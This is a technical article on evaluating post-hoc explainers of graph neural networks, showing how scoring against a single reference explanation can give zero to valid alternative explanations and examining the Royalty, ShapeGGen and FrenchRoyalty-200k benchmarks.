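# Benchmarking explainers of graph models when a prediction has several valid explanations

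## Graph models, explainers and the score against one reference

A post-hoc explainer is a method that takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and returns the parts of the input it identifies as responsible for that prediction. When the input is a graph, those parts are usually nodes or edges. Researchers often test an explainer by comparing its answer with a reference explanation, which the benchmark treats as correct (many papers call it the ground truth). The more the two overlap, the higher the score. Researchers have not settled on how to do this well. *A Semantic Framework for Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations in Link Prediction* (Balbi, Bindt and colleagues) calls the comparison of explainers on graphs of facts an open issue. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) argues that current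 metrics often fail to show whether an explanation has found the true causes.

### How a graph model scores a missing fact

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A knowledge graph represents facts as triples (subject, predicate, object), such as (Louis, hasParent, Anne). The subject and object are nodes, and the predicate is the label on a directed edge from the subject to the object. Several edges with different labels can join the same two nodes.

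Even the largest knowledge graphs lack many true facts. Link prediction estimates whether a missing triple is true. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, give the example of the dancer Mikhail Baryshnikov. If the graph records that he studied at the Vaganova Academy, it should also record that he lived in Russia. The triple about the academy is a natural explanation of that prediction.

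Graph neural networks make such predictions by message passing. Every node starts with a vector of numbers, and each layer of the network updates all the vectors at once. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks the update into three steps. The model first computes a message between two nodes from their current vectors and the relation between them. It then aggregates the messages each node receives from its neighbours, for instance by adding them up. Finally, it combines the result with the node's own vector to produce a new one. After one layer a node's vector carries information about its neighbours, after two layers about the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. With the trained weights fixed, only the part of the graph within that reach can affect a node's prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest.

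A relational graph convolutional network (RGCN) adapts message passing to knowledge graphs, where edges have labels and directions. In the version of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, one layer updates node *i* in two steps:

$$m_i = \sum_{r}\sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \frac{W_r x_j}{c_{i,r}}, \qquad x_i' = \sigma(m_i + W_0 x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's vector before the layer and $x_i'$ the vector after it, $m_i$ is the sum of the incoming messages, and $N_r(i)$ is the set of the node's neighbours under relation *r*. The model multiplies each neighbour's vector by a matrix $W_r$ specific to the relation and direction, so a parent and a spouse contribute differently. The constant $c_{i,r}$ is often the number of such neighbours, which turns the inner sum into an average. The last term carries over the node's own vector, and σ is a simple non-linear function.

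The final vectors, or embeddings, go into a scoring function. The usual choice is DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, introduced:

$$f(s, r, o) = e_s^T R_r e_o = \sum_k e_{s,k}\, r_k\, e_{o,k}$$

The matrix $R_r$ is diagonal, so the score is a sum of three-way products, one for each dimension of the vectors. A logistic function turns the score into a probability. Schlichtkrull and colleagues make false triples by replacing the subject or object of each known triple with a random node, then train the model to score the known triples higher.

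DistMult is simple but works well. On a subset of the Freebase knowledge graph, Yang and colleagues found the right entity among the model's top ten candidates in 57.7% of cases, against 53.9% for the next best of the four other models they compared. But swapping *s* and *o* in the formula changes nothing, so the model gives the same score to "Louis has Anne as a parent" and "Anne has Louis as a parent". *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls this assumption of symmetry "clearly unrealistic". It will matter below because the rules behind reference explanations often have a direction.

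### What two explainers return

GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, looks for a small subgraph that is enough to keep the model's prediction likely. It does this by maximising the mutual information between the prediction and the subgraph, which for a fixed model means minimising the model's uncertainty when given only that subgraph. Because a graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, the method uses a mask of edge weights. It gives each edge an adjustable number, converts that number to a weight between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and multiplies the edge by the weight. An edge with weight 1 passes its messages in full, and an edge with weight 0 passes nothing.

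The explainer then runs the model on the masked graph, measures how far the probability of the original prediction has fallen, and improves the mask by gradient descent without changing the model. One penalty grows with the sum of the mask, which favours small explanations, and another pushes the mask's weights towards 0 or 1. Finally, the explainer drops the edges with low weights and returns the rest. For a predicted link, it learns two masks, one for each endpoint. The optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best subgraph, but Ying and colleagues report that it often finds good ones.

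ExplaiNE starts from a different question: how much would the probability of the predicted link change if an existing link were slightly weaker? Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2019), in *ExplaiNE*, designed it for network embeddings, which are models that place each node at a point in space and predict links from the positions. Let $a_{ik}$ be the strength of the existing link between nodes *i* and *k*, equal to 1 in the data, and let $g_{ij}^*$ be the predicted probability of a link between *i* and *j*. ExplaiNE computes the derivative

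$$\frac{\partial g_{ij}^*}{\partial a_{ik}}$$

and ranks the existing links by it. A large positive value means that weakening the link would lower the prediction, so the link counts as an explanation. In their illustration, a friendship network of 34 members of a karate club, some of a member's friendships pull him towards the predicted new friend and others pull him away.

Kang and colleagues give two reasons not to measure a link's effect by deleting it. Each deletion would require refitting the embedding, which is too slow for more than a few links. Refitting can also produce an entirely different arrangement of the nodes, which makes the change in probability erratic. The derivative avoids both problems. It is the product of the link's effect on the embedding and the embedding's effect on the probability, and both can be calculated without refitting.

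Kang and colleagues make the method fast enough for large networks by considering only links that touch node *i* and ignoring the indirect movement of the other nodes. Their experiments suggest that the best explanation tends to be among those links. The restriction is a bigger problem for facts that follow from a chain of triples. Suppose the prediction is (Marie, hasGrandparent, Anne), and the reason is that Marie has Louis as a parent and Louis has Anne as a parent. Only the first of these triples touches Marie, so the fast version of ExplaiNE, run from Marie's side, can never return the second.

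### Scoring an answer against the reference

Suppose the graph surrounding that prediction has ten triples. The reference explanation consists of two of them, (Marie, hasParent, Louis) and (Louis, hasParent, Anne). An explainer gives the first a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.4. It also gives 0.7 to a triple about Marie's spouse, which is not in the reference, and 0.1 to each of the other seven.

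To turn weights into a set of triples, someone has to pick a threshold. Three counts then describe the answer: the true positives (TP) are triples in both the answer and the reference, the false positives (FP) are in the answer only, and the false negatives (FN) are in the reference only. The common scores are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the answer that is in the reference.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the reference that is in the answer.
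- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- Jaccard score = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the number of triples the two sets share, divided by the number found in either.

| Answer | Triples returned | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights above 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Weights above 0.3 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| The whole graph | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

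The result in the last row holds in general. The whole graph contains every possible reference, so returning it always gives a recall of 1, and recall alone does not distinguish a good explainer from one that does nothing. Precision has the opposite weakness, since an explainer that returns only one triple gets a precision of 1 if that triple is correct. F1 and the Jaccard score penalise both extra and missing triples.

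The first two rows come from the same weights, but the Jaccard score doubles between them. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triple from the reference has a higher weight than a randomly chosen triple outside it, with ties counting half. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, and the reference triple has the higher weight in all but one, where the weights are 0.4 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94. An explainer that gave every triple the same weight would get 0.5.

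PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph models, offers precision, recall, F1 and AUROC for comparing a mask with a reference, with a default threshold of 0.5. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, use the Jaccard score and keep the top 25% of nodes or edges from every explainer. Keeping a fixed share can limit the score. If a graph has 100 edges and the reference contains 2 of them, an explanation of 25 edges cannot score above 0.08, however good the ranking. In their own tests, Ying and colleagues attached small house-shaped patterns to a random graph and treated the edges of each pattern as the reference. Instead of a fixed share, they set the size limit of the explanation to the size of the reference, which nobody knows outside a benchmark.

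In *A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2021) ran GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE on an RGCN with a DistMult output, using the Royalty datasets of facts about royal families. GNNExplainer had a recall of 1 on every predicate, but its explanations contained up to 20 triples on average, while the references had one or two. For the predicate hasSpouse, it scored higher than ExplaiNE on F1 (0.792 against 0.65) but lower on the Jaccard score (0.328 against 0.388). Halliwell and colleagues concluded that F1 does not suit the task.

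That conclusion is doubtful. For any single answer, the Jaccard score equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two scores always rank two answers in the same order. A reversal can only come from how one counts or averages over many predictions. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. When recall is 1, precision equals the Jaccard score, yet GNNExplainer's precision on hasSpouse is 0.656, twice its Jaccard score. Halliwell and colleagues do not explain the difference. The finding that the answers are long still holds, but the table is weak evidence for preferring one score to the other.

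### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These will probably sound right, but they need not reflect how the model made its decisions. They think confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous because a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that someone will reoffend may rely on reasoning the model didn't use.

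Comparing an explanation with a reference directly measures plausibility, in the broad sense of agreement with the reason given by people or by a labelling rule. None of the formulas above includes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness, because such labels reflect people's ideas of what the model should do. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, make the same distinction. They call the AUROC against a reference "plausibility" and measure fidelity to the model separately, by checking how its output changes when it is given only the explanation or everything except the explanation.

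Many benchmark designers nevertheless take high overlap as a sign that the explainer describes the model correctly. They assume that only one correct explanation exists, that they know it, and that the model uses it.

A benchmark's makers can know why a fact is true if they planted the pattern or wrote the rule themselves, but that doesn't tell them why a model predicted it. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on a graph explainer of the same name, compares collecting reference explanations for a model's predictions to "asking the trained model what it was thinking", and calls it impossible.

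The third part is the weakest for the models in this section. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explainers, warns that it is not always clear whether the model used the reference in its decision. Longa and colleagues try to guard against this by discarding every model with a training accuracy below 95%. The RGCN of Halliwell and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.746 on one Royalty dataset and 0.703 on the other, although the facts it had to predict follow from simple rules. DistMult also gives (Marie, hasGrandparent, Anne) and (Anne, hasGrandparent, Marie) the same score, so the model cannot have learned the grandparent rule exactly as it appears in the reference. When an explainer does badly under these conditions, either the explainer or the underlying embedding may be at fault. Halliwell's summary of his thesis, *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link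 Predictions on Knowledge Graphs* (2022), lists distinguishing the two as future work.

Halliwell and colleagues chose rules that give each triple exactly one reference explanation, so that only one explanation would be correct. Halliwell calls this the simplified case and notes that in practice there is often more than one way to explain a prediction.

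## How a correct explanation can score zero

Take a family of three: a person A, A's parent P, and P's parent C. The task is to predict (A, hasGrandparent, C). The graph records each tie between parent and child twice, once from either side:

- a1 = (A, hasParent, P)
- a2 = (P, hasChild, A)
- b1 = (P, hasParent, C)
- b2 = (C, hasChild, P)

Either a1 or a2 establishes that P is A's parent, and either b1 or b2 establishes that C is P's parent. The prediction therefore follows from (a1 or a2) and (b1 or b2).

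A support is a set of triples that is enough to yield the prediction, but would not be if any triple were removed. Taking one triple from each bracket gives four supports of two triples each. All four are valid because hasParent and hasChild express the same fact in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has only {a1, b1} as its reference explanation.

| Answer | Enough for the prediction? | Jaccard score against {a1, b1} |
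|---|---|---|
| {a1, b1} | yes | 1 |
| {a1, b2} | yes | 1/3 |
| {a2, b1} | yes | 1/3 |
| {a2, b2} | yes | 0 |
| {a1} | no | 1/2 |
| {a1, a2} | no | 1/3 |

The support {a2, b2} shares no triple with the reference, so it scores zero, the same as two triples picked from an unrelated part of the graph. Some wrong answers score higher. The triple a1 alone establishes nothing about C, but it scores 1/2, higher than three of the four supports. The pair {a1, a2} gives the same family tie twice, yet it scores the same as the two mixed supports.

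Switching to another score doesn't help. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0 for {a2, b2}. If the graph has six further triples and the explainer gives weight 1 to a2 and b2 and weight 0 to everything else, the AUROC is 0.375, which is worse than the 0.5 it would get by giving every triple the same weight.

Suppose a benchmark has thousands of such predictions, and one explainer always returns the hasParent triples while another always returns the hasChild triples. The first averages a score of 1 and the second 0. If the benchmark's makers had written the rule with hasChild, the ranking would be reversed. An explainer that picks among the four supports at random averages 5/12, or about 0.42.

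Whether the zero is unfair depends on the model. An RGCN can learn to rely on hasChild triples and largely ignore hasParent triples, or the other way round. The benchmark gives {a2, b2} a score of 0 in both cases. That score is unfair if the model relies on hasChild, because {a2, b2} is then the faithful answer. If the model relies on hasParent, {a2, b2} is valid by the family rule but misdescribes the model.

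### Where the extra explanations come from

In the family example, the graph is the source of the multiple valid explanations. The labelling rule has one condition for calling C a grandparent (C is a parent's parent), and the graph satisfies it in four ways. One cause of this is storing a relation together with its inverse, and another is having a second route between the same two nodes.

A labelling rule can also allow several different reasons for the same label. Suppose the benchmark's makers add the rule that full siblings have the same grandparents, and the graph contains (A, hasSibling, S) and (S, hasGrandparent, C). These two triples form a fifth support that does not involve P. The same problem arises with molecules and synthetic graphs when a class includes every graph that contains either of two patterns.

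Finally, equally accurate models can rely on different evidence. Suppose that in the data every grandparent is also the grandchild's godparent, and nobody else is. One model might learn the family rule and another might only check for the triple (A, hasGodparent, C), but both would make the same predictions. The faithful explanation of the second model is that one triple, which scores 0 against every support that follows from the family rules.

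A longer list of references can handle a graph with several supports, provided someone lists them all. Under a best-match score, which takes the highest Jaccard score over the list, each of the four supports would get 1. The list can also cover several labelling reasons if the benchmark's makers know them all. But it can't identify the evidence a particular model relies on, because that varies between models and the list has to stay the same for all of them. Adding the godparent triple would give credit to the explainer that correctly describes the godparent model, but also to an explainer that returned the same triple for a model that never used it.

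### Redundant evidence as a pitfall

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, named redundant evidence as one way comparisons with reference explanations go wrong. They did not want to abandon references. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review of explanation methods, they prefer synthetic data with known explanations, as long as the data avoid certain pitfalls.

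They took this view partly because they distrusted the main alternative, which is to delete the explanation from the graph and see whether the model's output changes. Suppose a class consists of graphs that contain motif A or motif B (a motif is a small recurring pattern of nodes and edges), and one graph contains both. Deleting A leaves B, so the output stays the same and A appears unimportant. The same happens if B is deleted instead. In the family example, deleting {a1, b1} leaves {a2, b2}, which is still enough to derive the prediction.

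Faber and colleagues regard this as an error, since both motifs matter. Whether it is one depends on what the explanation is for. Either motif is enough for the prediction, so neither is required. Deletion correctly shows this, but the explainer may not have been built to find what is required. The objection is a reason not to use deletion as the only test, but it does not show that deletion measures nothing. Faber and colleagues also object that deleting parts of a graph produces inputs unlike the model's training data, which may distort the result.

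Later papers describe the redundant-evidence pitfall in two ways. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), which presents a method for explaining what a model has learned about a whole class, describes the situation in the family example, where several references are correct but the benchmark compares the explainer's answer with only one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a model that needs only part of a motif to recognise it, so an explainer shouldn't be expected to return the whole motif.

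A sufficient explanation gets a Jaccard score of zero only if it lies entirely outside the reference, while one that lies inside the reference loses only part of the score. The house motif that Ying and colleagues used as a reference has five nodes and six edges, which form a square with a triangular roof. Suppose that a model recognises the house from the square alone or from the triangle alone. An explainer that returns the three edges of the triangle scores 3/6, and one that returns the four edges of the square scores 4/6. Both lose points for leaving out edges that aren't needed for the prediction. The benchmark's reference is also too large in this example, because the triangle is enough and the whole house is therefore not a smallest sufficient set.

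*GNNInterpreter* avoids the problem by not using reference explanations. It generates a graph for each class and checks how strongly the model assigns that graph to the class, on the grounds that nobody knows which features the model learned. Running the method again from another random start can produce a different graph for the same class. Evaluating without references is reasonable for explanations of a class, but the method doesn't carry over directly to explaining one prediction, where the explainer must choose among the parts of a given graph.

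The other pitfalls also arise from a gap between the reference and what the model does:

- A model may have a default. If it outputs class 0 unless it finds motif B, it never needs motif A, even though A is the reference for class 0. The true reason is that B is absent, and no set of edges in the graph can express that.
- The reference may be trivial to find. If it consists of the nearest neighbours of the node in question, a method that ignores the model can score well.
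- The model may perform badly, as the RGCN did on the Royalty datasets.
- The model's architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the reference.

*Zorro* reports that, on a synthetic dataset with house motifs, a simple gradient-based explainer had a precision of 0.94 when the model still had random weights and 0.87 after full training. Most of the nodes it returned for the untrained model belonged to the house, although that model had not yet learned anything about houses. A benchmark that can give zero to a correct explanation can also give a nearly perfect score to one that reflects nothing the model has learned.

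### Three benchmarks built to avoid the pitfalls

Faber and colleagues designed three experiments, named infection, community and saturation in their code. The code released with *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* repeats each experiment ten times by default. It uses a four-layer graph neural network for infection and community, and a one-layer network for saturation.

In the infection experiment, some nodes start out infected and the model predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected one. The reference is the path along which the infection would reach the node. This makes the correct explanation unusually clear, except when there are two such paths. Suppose an infected person U has contact with W1 and W2, who both have contact with V. If the benchmark lists only the path through W1, an explainer that returns the equally valid path through W2 scores 0. Unlike the family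 example, this one has no mixed supports, because the edge from U to W1 and the edge from W2 to V don't form a path, so an explainer that returns a complete path scores either 1 or 0.

One remedy is to leave out nodes with several valid explanations. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) does this by explaining only nodes with a unique infection path. The restriction removes the false zeros, but also every case in which an explainer has to deal with more than one valid explanation. A good score on the remaining nodes is therefore no evidence that the explainer handles the others sensibly, for instance by returning one complete path instead of parts of several.

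The community experiment applies the explainers to a model that assigns nodes to communities, or groups of densely linked nodes. The saturation experiment tests negative evidence, or edges that count against the predicted class. It also tests a weakness of gradient-based methods. When a model already has ample evidence for a class, slightly more or less barely changes the output, so the gradient can be close to zero even for edges that matter.

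*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* reran the experiment on negative evidence and found that GNNExplainer gives edges that count against the prediction a weight of zero, the same as irrelevant edges. A method that ranks edges by the gradient of the output recovered the reference. GNNExplainer misses these edges because it keeps only those that make the prediction likely. With two classes, a simple remedy is to have GNNExplainer explain the opposite class, which makes it keep the negative evidence and drop the rest. An explainer can therefore lose points because the benchmark defines an explanation differently, even when the reference is unique and the model uses it.

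Faber and colleagues tested five explainers, which *GraphFramEx* (2022), a later benchmark, lists as saliency, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. Saliency and integrated gradients use the gradient of the output, occlusion removes parts of the input, and PGM-Explainer fits a simpler probabilistic model to the predictions. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, PGM-Explainer did badly, the others had mixed results at best, and no method mastered all three datasets. *GraphFramEx* gives the accuracy of the underlying models as 0.81 to 1.00. At the lower end, almost one prediction in five was wrong, so the pitfall of a weak model may have affected some results.

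These results show that explainers have different weaknesses even when the benchmark's makers have tried to rule out ambiguity. But because the new experiments changed the tasks as well as the references, they don't show how much of the poor performance on earlier benchmarks came from redundant evidence. Later benchmarks that followed the same advice didn't settle which explainer is best either. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that Agarwal and colleagues built a synthetic graph generator of this kind and found that SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, performed best. On three real datasets they had modified to have unique explanations, gradient-based methods performed best.

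*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the infection task. It uses Faber and colleagues' code to generate a random network of contacts, makes 2% of the people initial carriers and simulates the spread of the disease. The reference for each person infected at the end is a chain of infections recorded during the simulation, so everyone has a single reference and nobody is discarded. However, the model is trained only to predict who will be infected, without information about how the data arose. If the disease could have reached someone by two routes, the prediction gives no reason to prefer the recorded one. An explainer that returns the other route may describe the model accurately and still fail to match the reference.

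### How often one prediction has several explanations

*Zorro* offers early evidence on how common the problem is in trained models. It measures whether part of the input is enough for a prediction by keeping that part and filling in the rest at random. The input is a matrix *X* with a row for each node in reach of the model and a column for each feature. An explanation *S* selects some of the nodes and some of the features, and thereby the entries where the two meet. Its fidelity is

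$$F(S) = \Pr\left[\Phi(Y_S) = \Phi(X)\right]$$

where Φ is the model's predicted class and $Y_S$ is the matrix with the entries of *S* kept and every other entry replaced by a random value of the same feature from the dataset. The method estimates this probability from 100 random fillings. The links between nodes stay in place throughout.

Two separate parts of the input can both pass this test. *Zorro* gives the example of a model that predicts class 1 when the values of four nodes add up to at least 0, where every value lies between −2 and 3. If all four nodes have the value 3, any two of them guarantee the prediction, since they add up to 6 and the other two can add up to no less than −4. Each of the six possible pairs is therefore enough on its own, and some pairs have no node in common.

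To find an explanation, the method starts with a single node or feature and keeps adding the candidate that raises fidelity most, until fidelity reaches a threshold. A recursive version finds more explanations by calling itself twice, once without the features it has just used and once without the nodes. Each call stops when even all its remaining candidates together fall short of the threshold. A new explanation therefore shares either no nodes or no features with the one before it, so the two have no matrix entry in common.

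The fidelity threshold was 0.85, so the predicted class could change in up to 15% of the random fillings. For comparison, an empty explanation had a fidelity between 0.15 and 0.42 in the paper's main experiments, depending on the dataset and model. Those experiments use citation networks, where nodes are documents, links are citations and features describe the words in each document. About half of the 300 nodes in the study had between 2 and 10 explanations, and nodes with several explanations occurred with all four types of graph neural network.

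This is stronger evidence than a count of rules or paths, because the test involves the model itself. For many predictions, the model would reach the same class from different parts of its input, so a benchmark can't assume that each prediction has only one correct explanation. The figure comes from documents, where the evidence is words, so it is not an estimate for knowledge graphs, where the evidence is triples. It would probably also change with the threshold.

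The number of explanations also does not translate directly into zero scores. Two explanations count as disjoint if they use different words from the same documents, but a benchmark that compares only nodes would score them as a perfect match. The recursive procedure keeps each explanation disjoint from those found earlier in the same chain of calls, but the call that removes features and the call that removes nodes run independently, so some of the 2 to 10 explanations for a node may share entries.

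A search for disjoint explanations misses most of the overlapping ones, which are probably far more numerous, according to *Zorro*. If such a search on the family graph finds {a1, b1} and sets those triples aside, it can then find only {a2, b2}. It reports two of the four explanations and misses the mixed supports, which a benchmark with one reference would score at 1/3.

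## How reference explanations are made, one per prediction or all of them

Most benchmark makers take reference explanations from how the labels were made rather than searching a trained model for them. They write the rule or plant the pattern that makes a label true, then use the triples or edges that satisfied it as the reference explanation. Some design the data so that every label has a single cause, while others try to list all the causes.

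### Rules that leave one explanation

Halliwell and colleagues built the Royalty datasets with rules in the form of Horn clauses, which have one or more conditions and exactly one conclusion. The rule for grandparents is

$$\text{hasGrandparent}(X, Y) \leftarrow \text{hasParent}(X, P) \land \text{hasParent}(P, Y)$$

where *X*, *P* and *Y* stand for any three people, with the conclusion on the left of the arrow and the conditions on the right.

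A semantic reasoner, a program that derives new facts from a knowledge graph, applies the rules by forward chaining. It finds triples that match all the conditions of a rule, adds the conclusion to the graph as a new triple, and repeats this until the rules yield no new triples. Each time a rule fires, the reasoner also records the triples that matched the rule's conditions, which is called rule tracing. For example, from (Marie, hasParent, Louis) and (Louis, hasParent, Anne), it derives (Marie, hasGrandparent, Anne) and stores the two parent triples as the explanation. The model later has to predict the derived triple, and the explainer has to recover the stored triples.

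Rule tracing works with any graph and any set of rules, without hand-annotated explanations. The reference explanation is exact in that its triples did produce the label, though the model may not rely on them.

| Conclusion | Conditions | Dataset | Derived triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| hasSpouse(X, Y) | hasSpouse(Y, X) | both | 3,763 of 7,526 |
| hasSuccessor(X, Y) | hasPredecessor(Y, X) | Royalty-20k | 2,003 of 6,277 |
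| hasPredecessor(X, Y) | hasSuccessor(Y, X) | Royalty-20k | 2,159 of 6,277 |
| hasGrandparent(X, Y) | hasParent(X, P), hasParent(P, Y) | Royalty-30k | 7,736 of 7,736 |

Halliwell and colleagues point out that hasPredecessor could correlate with hasParent, as one would expect where thrones pass from parent to child. A parent triple could then explain who preceded whom as well as the reversed succession triple does. Splitting the data into two datasets removes this conflict, because Royalty-20k has no hasParent triples and Royalty-30k has none about succession. Neither has hasChild, so the family example has one support instead of four. The grandparent rule can still match twice if both of X's parents are children of Y, which happens when siblings or half-siblings have a child.

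### Royalty scores that do not add up

GNNExplainer's answers on these datasets were too long, but ExplaiNE made a different kind of error. For the triple (Albert III, Count of Everstein, hasSpouse, Richeza of Poland), the reference explanation is the same marriage with the spouses swapped. ExplaiNE instead returned Richeza's marriage to Alfonso VIII of León and Castile, which has the right predicate and wife but the wrong husband.

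The mismatch between GNNExplainer's precision and its Jaccard score on hasSpouse is one of several in the results:

| Explainer | Predicate | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | hasSpouse | 0.656 | 1 | 0.328 |
| GNNExplainer | hasSuccessor | 0.182 | 1 | 0.178 |
| GNNExplainer | hasGrandparent | 0.067 | 1 | 0.133 |
| ExplaiNE | hasSpouse | 0.754 | 0.571 | 0.388 |
| ExplaiNE | hasGrandparent | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

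GNNExplainer's recall is 1, so its precision and Jaccard score should be equal in every row. But its precision is twice the Jaccard score on hasSpouse and half the Jaccard score on hasGrandparent.

Pooling might explain why the two columns disagree. A researcher can calculate a score for each prediction and average the results, or pool the counts by adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all predictions and calculating the score once. Suppose one answer has 1 triple and another has 9, and each contains its single reference triple. The average precision is (1 + 1/9) / 2 = 0.56, but the pooled precision is 2/10 = 0.2. The columns would still agree if both were calculated the same way, so pooling can explain the disagreement only if Halliwell and colleagues averaged one score and pooled the other.

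Even that doesn't work. All references for a given predicate have the same size, so when recall is 1, the average can't be lower than the pooled value. Halliwell and colleagues would have had to average precision and pool the Jaccard score to get the hasSpouse row, and do the opposite to get the hasGrandparent row.

On hasGrandparent, the precision of 0.067 seems to be wrong, rather than the Jaccard score of 0.133. With two triples in each reference, that precision would require answers of about 30 triples on average, but the reported maximum is 20. The Jaccard score requires only about 15 or more. ExplaiNE's scores on the same predicate are also inconsistent, because an answer's Jaccard score can't exceed its precision. The factors of almost exactly 2 and 1/2 suggest a counting mistake or an unstated convention. Until someone recomputes the scores, the Royalty results are poor evidence for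 ranking the two explainers, but the datasets are still usable.

### Planted motifs that all count

Agarwal and colleagues took another route to a single reference with ShapeGGen, their generator of synthetic graphs. It avoids redundant evidence by making the label a count. The generator first creates many small subgraphs, each with a copy of the same motif at its core. It then joins them with random edges, but rejects any edge that would put a node near more than *K* motifs. The label of node *v* is

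$$y(v) = \big(\text{number of motifs with a node in } N(v)\big) - 1$$

where *N(v)* is the set of the node's direct neighbours. In the base dataset the motif is a house and *K* is 2, so a node near one house belongs to class 0 and a node near two houses belongs to class 1. If a node has two houses nearby, neither is redundant, because removing either would change the correct label to class 0.

This reasoning holds for class 1 but not for class 0. The generator puts at least one house near every node, so the presence of one house carries no information about the class. A model can predict class 0 whenever it fails to find a second house. The true reason for class 0 is therefore the absence of a second house, which is the default-class pitfall that Faber and colleagues described. The benchmark nevertheless uses the house that is present as the reference explanation.

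ShapeGGen's node features give reason to doubt Agarwal and colleagues' statement that it produces unique reference explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual argument for synthetic data, which is that a model must capture the planted pattern to train successfully because that pattern is the only cause of the label. But ShapeGGen assigns the labels first and then draws some of each node's features from a distribution that depends on the node's label. In the base dataset, 4 of the 11 features depend on the label in this way. A model can therefore predict the class at least partly from a node's own features, without using the houses.

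The benchmark has a separate reference for features, which marks the four informative ones. But the references for nodes and edges stay the same whether a model uses the houses, the features or both. Training a classifier on the features alone would show how serious this problem is. Agarwal and colleagues note that a higher setting for class separation would make the task easier for such a classifier, so the answer depends on the generator's settings.

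The reference also covers a wider area than the label, which counts houses that touch a node's direct neighbours. The reference marks every house node within the model's reach, which is three steps in the base dataset. Suppose a class 1 node has the two houses that determine its label and three more houses a little further away, all within reach. The reference then contains 25 nodes, although only 10 of them belong to the houses that determine the label. An explainer that returns only those 10 has a Jaccard score of 10/25 = 0.4, while one that returns all five houses scores 1.

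ShapeGGen thus outputs one reference per node, but that reference is often not a support. A user could fix both problems by making all the features uninformative and restricting the reference to the houses that the label counts, though class 0 would still need a different treatment.

### Listing every explanation

*User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations* (2021) introduced FrenchRoyalty-200k, a dataset that allows several explanations for the same triple. In *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue describe how they built it from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. They used the same reasoner as for the Royalty datasets but wrote several rules for each predicate. The reasoner stores the triples that triggered each rule.

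| Predicate | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| hasSpouse | 3 |
| hasGrandparent | 6 |
| hasBrother | 7 |
| hasSister | 7 |
| hasChild | 9 |
| hasParent | 9 |

These figures count kinds of explanation, not the sets of triples that explain a particular prediction. Some rules will not match a given pair of people. Others can match more than once, for example if a rule uses a shared parent and the two people share both parents.

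The rules fall into two groups. Logical derivation rules are always true. For example, if Y is a child of X, then X is a parent of Y. The reasoner applies these rules whenever their conditions match, and adds both the conclusion and its explanation. Partial explanation rules may be false without further information, such as someone's gender. For example, if A and B have the same parent, B may be A's brother or sister. The reasoner applies a partial rule only if its conclusion is already in the graph or follows from another rule, so the rule adds an alternative explanation without adding a false fact.

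The restriction keeps the graph correct but changes what counts as an explanation. The reasoner accepts the shared parent as an explanation of (A, hasBrother, B) only because it already has that triple. A shared parent is not enough to conclude that B is A's brother, so it is not a support. If B were a woman, the same evidence would explain (A, hasSister, B) equally well. An explainer that returns the shared parent shows why the model links A and B as siblings, but not why it predicts a brother.

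Incomplete explanations may still be worth including, because people often accept an incomplete reason when the rest is obvious. Halliwell and colleagues collected ratings from 42 people to separate intuitive explanations from unintuitive ones. However, the reference set mixes complete derivations with partial evidence, and an explainer can match either. A benchmark that kept the two apart could report how often an explainer returns a complete derivation.

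Reported sizes of the dataset differ. Gandon, Halliwell and Lecue report more than 200,000 triples, which fits the dataset's name, in *Evaluation d’explications pour la prédiction de liens dans les graphes de connaissances*, a French summary of their own work. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), whose software library *GRAINSACK* includes the dataset, count 12,357 triples, 2,125 entities and 6 relations.

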